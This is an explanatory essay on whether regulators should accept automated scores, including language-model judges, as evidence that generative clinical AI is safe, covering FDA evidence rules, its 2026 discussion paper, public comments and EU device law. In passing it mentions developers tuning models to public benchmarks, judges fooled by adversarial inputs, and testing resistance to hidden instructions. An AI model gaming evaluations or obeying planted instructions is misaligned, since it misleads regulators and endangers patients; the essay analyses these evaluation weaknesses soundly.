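# Should regulators accept automated scores as evidence that clinical AI is safe?

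## What are automated scores for clinical AI?

An automated score is a measure of quality or safety that software computes without a person judging each output. Companies that sell generative clinical AI, which produces open-ended text or images for use in care, rely on these scores because their products generate far more text than clinicians have time to check. Regulators and hospitals then have to decide how much weight to give the scores as evidence of safety.

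A hospital might use an AI tool to draft discharge summaries, which inform a patient's family doctor about what happened in hospital and what has to happen next. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a summary typically covers diagnoses, medications, allergies and test results, and a single clinician often has to compile it from admission notes, ward-round entries and operation notes. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* links the quality of these documents to medication safety, follow-up and the risk of readmission within 30 days.

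When a patient is ready to leave, the tool writes a draft from the notes in the record, and a doctor reviews, edits and signs it. Separately, a language-model judge (a language model instructed to grade another system's output) receives the same record and the draft, and is asked to flag any draft with a serious error, such as a wrong dose, a missing new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged. The automated score is the share of drafts that the judge passed, which the manufacturer reports.

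The case is invented, but its parts exist. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a drafting tool built into the software of Epic, a large vendor of hospital record systems. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) at Stanford used a "jury" of ten language models to check AI discharge summaries for important facts.

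### Why open-ended output is hard to check

An estimated 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software turns a recording of a visit into a clinical note. Hospitals also used AI to write messages to patients (42%), produce discharge summaries for patients (34%) and run a patient-facing chatbot (32%).

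Software that drafts imaging reports is at an earlier stage. In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc software that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai announced in November that it had received the same status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status is meant to speed up review, but it does not allow a company to sell its software.

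Older medical AI mostly answered narrow questions. Software that looks for a collapsed lung on an X-ray is either right or wrong about each scan, so a tester can run it on scans with known answers and count the errors. An AI-drafted discharge summary has no single correct version to check against, since two good doctors would write different ones. The draft can fail by omitting something, inventing something, or burying the one instruction the family doctor has to act on. The output can also vary when the input stays the same, as the FDA noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), so a single test run is weaker evidence of how well the software works than it would be for a detector.

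In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) counted three kinds of error separately in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of the summaries, invented content in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. Only a third had none of these errors, but the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. The model is long out of date and the rates are a poor guide to current products, but evaluators still have to choose a headline number, and they could describe these same summaries as "10% inaccurate", "67% flawed" or "low potential for harm".

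### Benchmarks, clinicians and models as evaluators

In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) divide the available methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and using one model to evaluate another.

A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test cases with a defined scoring method. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions with fixed answers, which makes scoring easy and lets buyers compare products on identical material. But these questions are not very realistic, since clinical work rarely takes the form of multiple choice. Benchmarks can also include open-ended tasks. Grolleau and colleagues built one from the notes of 30 Stanford inpatients, with three key facts per patient that a good summary must include. One such fact was that the patient would return the following week to have a small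 skin cancer removed.

In clinician review, doctors judge the AI's output. In the Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the AI tool, without knowing which was which. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both. The researchers also asked whether the reviewers would trust each summary in routine care. Both of a summary's reviewers said they would for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. The main reason to use clinician reviewers is that they can notice problems that a scoring scheme leaves out.

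Human reviews are slow and expensive, and their results depend heavily on the product and on the human work it is compared with. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study at five London hospital sites in which reviewers saw a notable potential for harm in 26.2% of AI discharge summaries and 45.1% of clinicians' own. In a study of visit notes reported by HealthDay, however, blinded raters preferred the human notes in all five test cases. For a patient with acute back pain, the human note scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI note 20.3. The rubrics may be part of the problem, since those for human review of clinical notes largely predate generative AI, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (2024).

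Using a model as the evaluator removes the bottleneck of doctors' review, because a model can judge every draft every day and no panel of doctors will do that. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies of language-model judges in medicine from January 2023 to February 2026. Some judges score an output against a rubric, some pick the better of two outputs, some check facts against a reference, and some attach a safety label, as the discharge-summary judge does.

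Scoring systems often combine these methods. The Stanford system uses a fixed set of cases, facts chosen by clinicians, and language models as markers. A manufacturer's statement that its product "scored 95% on a clinical benchmark" therefore doesn't show who or what did the scoring.

### The types of automated score

The oldest type measures word overlap. Metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, which come from research on summarisation and translation, count the words or phrases that a draft shares with a human-written text. Suppose the doctor wrote "patient should not restart warfarin before the clinic visit". Warfarin prevents clots but can cause bleeding. A draft that omits only the word "not" is dangerous, but it scores 89% because it contains eight of the doctor's nine words. "Hold anticoagulation until reviewed in clinic" is correct but shares only one word. A newer metric, BERTScore, compares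 numerical representations of words so that synonyms can match, but Li and colleagues still class all three as measures of lexical similarity, not medical correctness. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Yim, 2023) compared such metrics with human counts of omitted and invented facts.

Fact comparison checks the clinical content more directly. Software splits the draft into small claims and looks for support for each one. "New atrial fibrillation, started apixaban 5 mg twice daily" yields four claims: the diagnosis, the drug, the dose and the frequency. If the record gives the dose as 2.5 mg, three of the four have support and the sentence scores 75%. VeriFact, a system that Grolleau and colleagues discuss, checks claims against the patient's whole record in this way. Grolleau and colleagues note that the record may itself be wrong or out of date,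 that the software has no inherent way to tell which facts matter most, and that one language model may extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another, which changes what a percentage means. Checking the draft's claims also cannot reveal what the draft leaves out. Their own system instead starts with the clinicians' key facts and looks for them in the draft.

In rubric grading, the evaluator checks an output, such as a clinical note, against a list of criteria. An item might be "Does the plan give a dose for every new drug?", and the score might be the share of items that the note satisfies. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) distilled a checklist from user feedback, with data from more than 21,000 clinical encounters. The team came from the University of Chicago and Abridge, which makes AI software for clinical notes. Basing the list on complaints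 from working clinicians is sensible, but errors that users never notice will not generate feedback and so will not become items.

The last type is the free-form language-model judge. The developer gives a model the record, the draft and a general instruction to flag serious errors, and the model returns a verdict, perhaps with a reason. Because the judge isn't limited to a fixed list, it may catch an error nobody anticipated, such as a draft that sends a patient home on two drugs that interact badly. But the developer also leaves it to the model to determine what counts as "serious", and that can change when someone rewords the prompt or switches to a newer model. The discharge-summary case uses this type of judge.

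### How to measure an evaluator

Researchers test an evaluator by comparing it with a reference standard, which is the judgement they treat as correct, usually that of a panel of clinicians. For the Stanford jury, this was the majority vote of seven physicians, who each marked every key fact as present or absent.

Suppose a panel reads 100 visit notes and finds a serious error in 10 of them. An automated judge also flags 10 notes, but only 5 of those are among the panel's 10.

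- Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the evaluator flags. Here it is 5 out of 10, or 50%.
- Specificity is the share of error-free outputs that it leaves alone. The panel cleared 90 notes and the judge wrongly flagged 5 of them, so specificity is 85 out of 90, or 94%.
- An agreement statistic measures how closely two raters' judgements match. Judge and panel gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 notes, which sounds impressive until one allows for luck.

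Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement statistic, corrects for chance agreement. If two raters each flag 10% of notes at random, they will agree on 82% of them, because both will pass most notes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters with those flag rates agree on 90% of notes, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which has a similar scale.

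Kappa counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, even though a patient may go home with the missed error uncorrected, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. Developers can usually reduce one but increase the other by making the evaluator stricter or more lenient. According to *CARE* (2026), current detectors for medical summaries offer no principled way to choose how strict to be. Lenient settings miss errors, and strict ones use up the time that the AI was supposed to save.

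Specificity can be very low in practice. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six language models judged AI agents that work inside health records. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the runs in which the agent had done everything correctly, a specificity of 44%. They were significantly more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence, so a judge's accuracy figure means little unless the report also states what information the judge received.

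The reference standard also has errors. In the Stanford study, agreement between a single physician and the majority of the other six averaged a kappa of 0.67. Some of a judge's apparent errors will therefore reflect disagreement among doctors.

### Where a score may count as evidence

A score can inform three decisions. The first is authorisation, when a regulator decides whether a product may be sold. In the United States, a manufacturer must show "a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" for a stated use (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, 2025). In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how benchmarks, followed by testing under clinical conditions, might provide that assurance for generative AI.

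Hospitals decide which products to buy, and for many products that decision is the only check. Sandalow and colleagues write that software that only transcribes clinical notes would likely fall outside the FDA's remit. A discharge-summary tool that only restates the record may well fall outside it too, in which case a hospital committee receives the manufacturer's score without a regulator reviewing it first.

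The remaining decision comes after release, when a hospital or manufacturer has to notice that a product has got worse and act on it. Relying on users to complain does not work very well. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that expanded from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users across a European university hospital, but received less feedback than during the pilot.

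The harm a judge's errors cause depends on how its scores are used. A judge that misses half of all serious errors makes a product look safer than it is, which could be disastrous when a regulator is deciding whether to authorise it. If the judge consistently misses the same proportion each month, a hospital could still use it to detect that errors have doubled. For a buyer ranking two products, the main concern is whether the judge scores one more leniently than the other.

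### Accurate scores and safe care

People often run together two questions about a score: whether it is accurate, and whether a good score means that patients are safe.

A score is accurate if it matches what competent clinicians would conclude from the same output. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 103 summaries of data from a cancer-care app. Some received low marks for completeness. When the researchers read those summaries, they found that the marks were low mainly because the summaries did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence, rather than because they left out clinical information.

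The same study shows how an accurate score could still mislead. Clinicians marked some summaries down for dosing errors, which the researchers traced to medication information that the clinicians expected but the AI model never received. An automated judge that saw only the model's input would probably have found nothing wrong. It would have been right about the text, but the doctor would still have been misinformed about the patient's drugs.

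Safety also depends on how people use the text. In the Dutch study, reviewers rated raw AI output, but in routine use at that hospital, physicians must review and edit each draft. Their editing might remove most of the dangerous errors, or they might come to trust the tool and stop looking closely. A family doctor might never open the summary. The London comparison was retrospective, so it could not capture any of this.

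In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for a patient outcome. Blood pressure is accepted as a surrogate for stroke because, in trials, lowering it also reduced strokes. Perfect agreement with a panel of doctors would not be enough to make an automated judge's pass rate a surrogate endpoint, because the doctors also grade the document rather than what happens to the patient.

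## What has the US Food and Drug Administration said about automated scores?

The FDA has no separate rule for automated scores and holds them to the same legal test as clinical trials. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 860.7, the agency judges safety and effectiveness on "valid scientific evidence". The definition lists well-controlled investigations first, but it also covers partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from this evidence that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not qualify.

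The definition does not require a person to grade every output, so an automated score can count as evidence, though how much it counts for is less clear. Under the same regulation, a device is effective if it gives "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of its target population. The proof must consist mainly of well-controlled investigations unless the FDA agrees to rely on something else. A pass rate from a language-model judge falls well short of this standard on its own.

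In practice, many devices reach the market with less evidence, because the requirements depend on the route. The most common route is the 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. A new kind of device that has no predicate and poses low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a category that later products can join. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

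Most 510(k) submissions rely on bench testing and contain no clinical trial, and older medical AI often reaches the market this way. In its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, as transcribed by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA counts computer simulations and software validation as non-clinical tests and considers their results alongside any clinical data. The FDA is used to seeing automated scores, such as a detector's sensitivity on stored scans. With generative AI, a person or a program has to decide whether each draft is acceptable, and the regulation does not settle whether a language model can do it.

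### What FDA scientists think of models as evaluators

At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, Aldo Badano of the agency's device laboratories compared benchmarks, clinicians and models as evaluators, according to the FDA summary. In slides also posted on the FDA site, Badano and Victor Garcia add that known methods may be enough for some products, while others may need new methods and metrics. A paper that Badano, Garcia and Mariia Sidulova released in September 2025 explains this in more detail.

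Garcia and colleagues argue for using a model as evaluator mostly because of cost and scale. A model can also keep running after release, when it might detect a decline sooner than occasional reviews would. Some evaluators also perform close to the level of experts. LLM-RadJudge, which counts errors in radiology reports, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.75 against six human readers, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among the readers themselves. (Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters rank the same items, and 1 means identical rankings.) VeriFact, which checks a draft's claims against the patient's record, agreed with the reference standard on 93% of sentences in AI-written hospital summaries, while agreement among individual readers was 85%.

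The VeriFact result was weaker on human-written summaries, where agreement fell to 67% for both the software and the clinicians. To show that AI summaries are as good as doctors' own, an automated evaluator needs to work equally well on both.

The scientists' main worry is that an evaluator's errors directly affect the score of the product it evaluates. A developer would first have to show that the evaluator adequately replicates human assessment, then keep retesting it in case its performance drifts. Evaluators have known biases. Some favour longer answers or output from the model they are built on, and the order of the answers can change the result in side-by-side comparisons. Adversarial inputs can also cause errors.

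Garcia and colleagues also distrust benchmarks. OpenAI models score above 95% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, but a model's MedQA score does not predict how well it does on a version that requires a conversation and the use of tools. In computer programming, subtle changes to a popular benchmark cut the scores of 51 models by an average of 39%, which suggests that developers had tuned the models to the test. These were older models, and newer ones may do better on both tasks, but public tests are still weak evidence because developers can train on them.

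The paper concludes that model-based evaluation may have a role "in complementing rather than replacing human evaluation", and that the best strategy will probably combine benchmarks, targeted expert review and model-assisted evaluation under human supervision. It carries a disclaimer that it gives the views of its three authors and not FDA policy, though they did the work at the agency's own laboratories.

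### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It is a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not guidance or policy. The agency says it does not intend the paper to convey what evidence it expects in future applications, and it leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Guidance could be years away, since the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance documents followed years after that, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

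Testers normally run software on a representative sample of inputs, but the FDA thinks this may not work for generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, quotes the agency as saying that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large". The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment similar to the way doctors are assessed. Nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet, so doctors sit exams and then practise under supervision. For generative AI, benchmarks would take the place of exams, and "clinical confirmation" would take the place of supervised practice.

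An exam works for doctors partly because anyone who passes it has also spent years on wards, so the score is also evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test. A language model can pass without that experience, and the MedQA result above is what one would expect in that case. The second stage therefore matters more for a device than the analogy implies.

How much testing a product needs would depend on its risk, which the FDA would plot on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it has four positions:

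- information that does not direct the user, such as a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice about whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is higher on the grid than advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy, which is near the low end, although both are only information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

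The FDA would look at substance, so a company could not lower its rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to the output. Functions that patients use might rate higher because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. Measurements that users cannot check might also rate higher. The agency would assess chatbots over realistic conversations, since a chat that opens with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. Sending too many or too few people to emergency care counts as a harm.

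If the FDA treated the discharge-summary tool from the earlier example as a device, the tool would probably fall towards the informational end, since a doctor signs every draft. But it could still rank high on the harm axis, because a wrong warfarin dose can kill. We don't know what evidence the FDA would then require. Covington points out that the FDA has not described the scrutiny it would apply to each region of the grid, or how the grid maps onto the three existing device classes.

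### Ten things to benchmark

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the most detailed description of the testing proposals and quotes the FDA at length. However, the company has a commercial interest, since it sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, including building language-model judges. It has been asking the FDA to accept such judges since 2024.

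The FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover. A sponsor would use the ones that fit its product's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How quickly the device responds as a case worsens, and whether it over- or under-reacts |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and hidden instructions, without refusing too much |
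| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
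| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Reading level, empathy, coercive language, encouragement to over-rely on the device |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrased inputs, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct | Multi-step tasks | Noticing tool errors, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

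Some of these are easy to score by machine. Ordinary software can check a kidney-adjusted dose against a formula, but assessing empathy or premature diagnosis takes judgement. The robustness tests multiply the number of outputs that need judging. Running 500 cases ten times each in five different wordings would produce 25,000 outputs, and a clinician spending five minutes on each would need more than 2,000 hours to read them. The FDA describes benchmarking as high-throughput testing, and it is hard to see how a sponsor could test at this scale without an automated evaluator.

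The FDA says sponsors should evaluate "the final user-facing device", as configured for real-world use, and "not the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that companies build products on.) The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that prompts, record retrieval, guardrails and the user interface can all change how a product performs. Two discharge-summary tools built on the same model can have quite different error rates if one of them retrieves only the last three days of notes. The underlying model's exam results are therefore very weak evidence of how the product performs.

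The FDA also recognises problems with public tests. Models may have seen the questions during training (contamination), nearly every product may score close to the maximum (saturation), and the test cases may not represent real patients. Sponsors could write their own tests, but those are harder to compare across products and easier to write in the product's favour. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether qualified third parties could maintain test data or run part of the assessment. A shared test that no developer has seen would deal with most of these problems, but someone would have to fund it and keep it secret.

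Sponsors would also have to fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, using rubrics based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts. Setting these in advance is especially important for language-model judges, because their verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. If a judge passes 97% of drafts with one prompt and 88% with a stricter one, a company that sees both results before choosing can pick the prompt that meets its threshold.

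But the FDA does not explain where the threshold should come from. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) makes this its main criticism. Acceptance criteria normally follow from a product's design requirements, and the FDA does not say how to write those requirements for a device whose output varies from run to run. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, argues that this question should have come before the discussion of risk and testing. Lenz also argues that benchmarking plus clinical confirmation is essentially ordinary verification and validation under new names. If so, that is somewhat reassuring about the proposals' legal footing, and Lenz thinks they mostly fit existing premarket processes.

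### A language model as adjudicator

The FDA would expect adjudicators, who decide whether a device's outputs are correct, to be independent of both the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. It adds that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). This is the closest the agency has come to accepting LLM judges as a source of premarket evidence.

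Innolitics takes the sentence as written confirmation that an independent, qualified judge is admissible. The sentence does presuppose that a sponsor might use one, but it gives no standard of accuracy. The FDA has also said that the whole paper sets no evidence expectations, so a sponsor who relied on the sentence in an application would have no assurance that the judge would be accepted.

Independence is also harder to define for software than for a doctor. Suppose the maker of the discharge-summary tool builds it on one company's model and uses a newer model from that company as the judge. That judge would not seem independent, since some evaluators prefer their own model's writing. The maker could switch to a competitor's model, but it would still influence the scores if its own engineers wrote the prompt that defines a "serious" error. Even if an outside party wrote the prompt, the two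 companies' models may have learned from much the same text and so miss the same mistakes.

Such judges could save companies a lot of money. Innolitics suggests that a company could pay clinicians to annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then use those annotations to train a judge for the rest. Under its 2024 proposal to the FDA, engineers and radiologists would audit the judge, with a target acceptance rate above 95%, and a second model would check the first.

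Serious errors are rare, so a judge could reach a 95% acceptance rate without catching any of them. If 1 report in 100 contains a serious error, a judge that passes every report will agree with the radiologists 99% of the time. The 1,000 annotated reports would include only about ten serious errors on which to measure sensitivity. A judge that caught nine of the ten would have an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 55% to almost 100%. A sponsor could fix this by adding reports with known errors to the annotated set, but that would make the set less like everyday practice.

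### Clinical confirmation and the choice of comparator

Benchmarks may miss problems that only appear with real users, so the FDA would want some confirmation under clinical or clinically representative conditions. It describes five forms, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

- Retrospective evaluation, in which the sponsor runs the device on stored inputs from real patients, with some synthetic cases where real data are thin.
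- Shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live clinic but the staff who treat the patients never see its output.
- Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
- Clinician adjudication of real cases, blinded or unblinded.
- A prospective clinical study, which may be a randomised trial.

The agency writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The FDA may therefore waive the last form, which is the only one that can properly measure how the device affects patients. In the first two forms the device has no effect on care, so they cannot show whether doctors would catch its errors or whether patients would do better. Actors have no illness to recover from, and adjudicators grade the output. It would be unreasonable to require a trial for a tool that suggests hydrocortisone, and devices with far higher stakes have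 reached the market on bench tests. But a sponsor could complete the first two stages with a language-model judge doing most of the grading, and it is unclear how much human judgement the FDA would then require.

The FDA is also considering what a device's open-ended outputs should be compared with. Its candidates include a clinical reference standard, a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with what the patient would otherwise face, such as a long wait for a specialist or no treatment.

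The choice of comparison can decide the result. In the London study, reviewers saw a potential for harm less often in the AI's discharge summaries than in the doctors' own. That makes the AI a clear improvement on the median doctor, but it still produced a potentially harmful document one time in four, which looks unfit for sale when judged against an expert panel's idea of a good summary. Both judgments are correct, and a company will naturally prefer the first. The comparison with ordinary doctors seems more relevant where the AI replaces their work, but it needs an automated evaluator that can grade human prose fairly, and VeriFact did worse on human prose.

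The FDA also notes that the right thing to test may be the clinician and the AI working together. That would suit the Dutch hospital, because a score for the raw draft doesn't measure the effect of the physicians' edits.

The FDA could tolerate more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to act on it.

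### What the FDA has authorised

In September 2026 Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorised a generative AI device. However, the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281), and Innolitics describes it as a cleared language-model function.

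The two statements probably count different things. UpDoc uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. According to Innolitics, the clearance covered "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", under a clinician's supervision. In other words, a language model talks to the patient, but fixed rules determine the medical content. UpDoc could therefore count as a language-model device because it contains a language model, but not as a generative AI device because the model does not generate the clinical decision. This explanation is an inference, since neither Innolitics nor the spokesperson addresses the other's count.

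UpDoc is a poor precedent for automated scores. Its fixed rules can be tested exhaustively by traditional methods, so its clearance shows little about how the FDA would treat an automated judge's scores of free-form clinical text. The spokesperson's statement implies that no company has yet shown what evidence is enough for draft radiology reports or open-ended medical chatbots.

Several companies with breakthrough designations are waiting for authorisation. They include Aidoc, Harrison.ai, a Radiology Partners subsidiary that also drafts reports from chest X-rays, and Modella AI, whose tool analyses pathology images together with clinical data. The FDA grants this status when it has a reasonable expectation that a device could offer more effective diagnosis or treatment of a serious condition, so a company can receive it long before its evidence is complete. The agency has also admitted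 some generative AI products to its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools that don't trigger device rules, and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The first applicant will have to negotiate the standard that later applicants will have to meet.

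### The comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, accepts testing but objects to the idea of competence. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under defined conditions and to report where a system is reliable and where it is not. It argues that a "competency" label would imply a general, human-like ability that the system does not have. This is a good point about wording and how buyers might read a certificate, but it is weaker as an argument about method,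 because the FDA already proposes to choose benchmark elements by intended use. Testing by task also does not solve the problem that led the agency to competence, which is that users can type almost anything into a chatbot, including things outside every listed task.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on the risk grid, and examples of when shadow deployment gives reliable enough evidence. It fears that a small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to a very different regulatory burden, and that companies would then design their products around the grid's boundaries. The grid currently has no formal legal effect, which partly addresses this concern. The request for worked examples is reasonable, because without them two reviewers could demand different evidence for the same product. The Chamber's request that the FDA not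 presume patient-facing tools are riskier is more contested. It argues that the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision are what matter. The counterargument is that for many such tools the patient is the only safeguard, and may be unable to recognise a bad answer.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Developers have the engineers, the data and access to the system, but they also have the most to gain from a high score, which is why the FDA wants independent adjudicators. Developers also cannot see how a tool behaves with one hospital's records and habits. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University,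 told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working but that "that's not always happening", and that hospitals should vet them as well. Developers can be liable for errors while someone else measures them, and their liability should not replace that measurement.

Medical and industry groups disagree about whether the existing system can cope. Before the paper came out, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation, which is close to what the FDA then proposed. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology had gone further after the 2024 committee meeting, arguing that the FDA needs to update its pathways for generative AI, while the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed held that the agency's current powers were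 sufficient. The legal test partly supports AdvaMed's view, since "valid scientific evidence" is flexible enough to admit a good automated score, but that flexibility doesn't help sponsors work out what to submit. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, complained in an earlier letter to the FDA that there were no standard protocols for proving a generative tool's clinical validity. The ten elements partly address this complaint, though they contain no pass marks.

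Some patient advocates think the discussion focuses on the wrong products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health. Owens also considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", so a company that makes no medical claim for its chatbot may never have to show the agency any score.

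## What do European and British regulators require?

Neither the European Union nor Britain has a rule on automated scores. In the EU, a generative tool that counts as a medical device comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The manufacturer decides and justifies how much clinical evidence the product needs, then writes a clinical evaluation, a review of the evidence on safety and performance that it must keep up to date. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the file is then checked by a notified body, an independent organisation, often a private company, that an EU government designates for this work. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this check.

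*Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) is the main source on what an evaluation of software should contain. It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which every member state has a representative. It asks for evidence of a valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it predates the arrival of generative AI in clinics.

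### The discharge-summary tool under the MDR

Suppose the maker of the discharge-summary tool submits its judge's pass rate to a notified body.

A valid clinical association is a well-founded link between the software's output and the condition it concerns. If software detects irregular heartbeats from stethoscope recordings, its manufacturer has to show that abnormal heart sounds are associated with irregular rhythms. This requirement is hard to apply to a discharge summary, which reports many conditions without measuring any of them. The nearest equivalent is probably evidence that later care depends on the items in the summary, such as medication changes and pending tests. The manufacturer could take this evidence from professional guidelines and published research. The automated score doesn't help here, because a 97% pass rate means only that the drafts mostly met the judge's criteria,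 and those criteria could still be wrong.

The evidence also has to match the manufacturer's claims. One of MDCG's worked examples is an app that rates sleep quality and predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. The literature already links sleep quality to general wellbeing but not to success with the machine, so the manufacturer needs its own study to support the prediction. A company that advertised fewer readmissions because of its AI summaries would similarly need evidence that the summaries reduce readmissions.

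Automated scores are most useful for assessing technical performance, which is the ability to produce the intended output accurately, reliably and precisely from the input. MDCG accepts evidence from software testing, curated databases and previously collected patient data. The manufacturer could therefore run the tool on thousands of stored admissions, have software check every claim in the drafts against the record, and repeat the runs to see how much the drafts vary. The manufacturer would also need to show that the software's checks could be trusted, which MDCG does not discuss.

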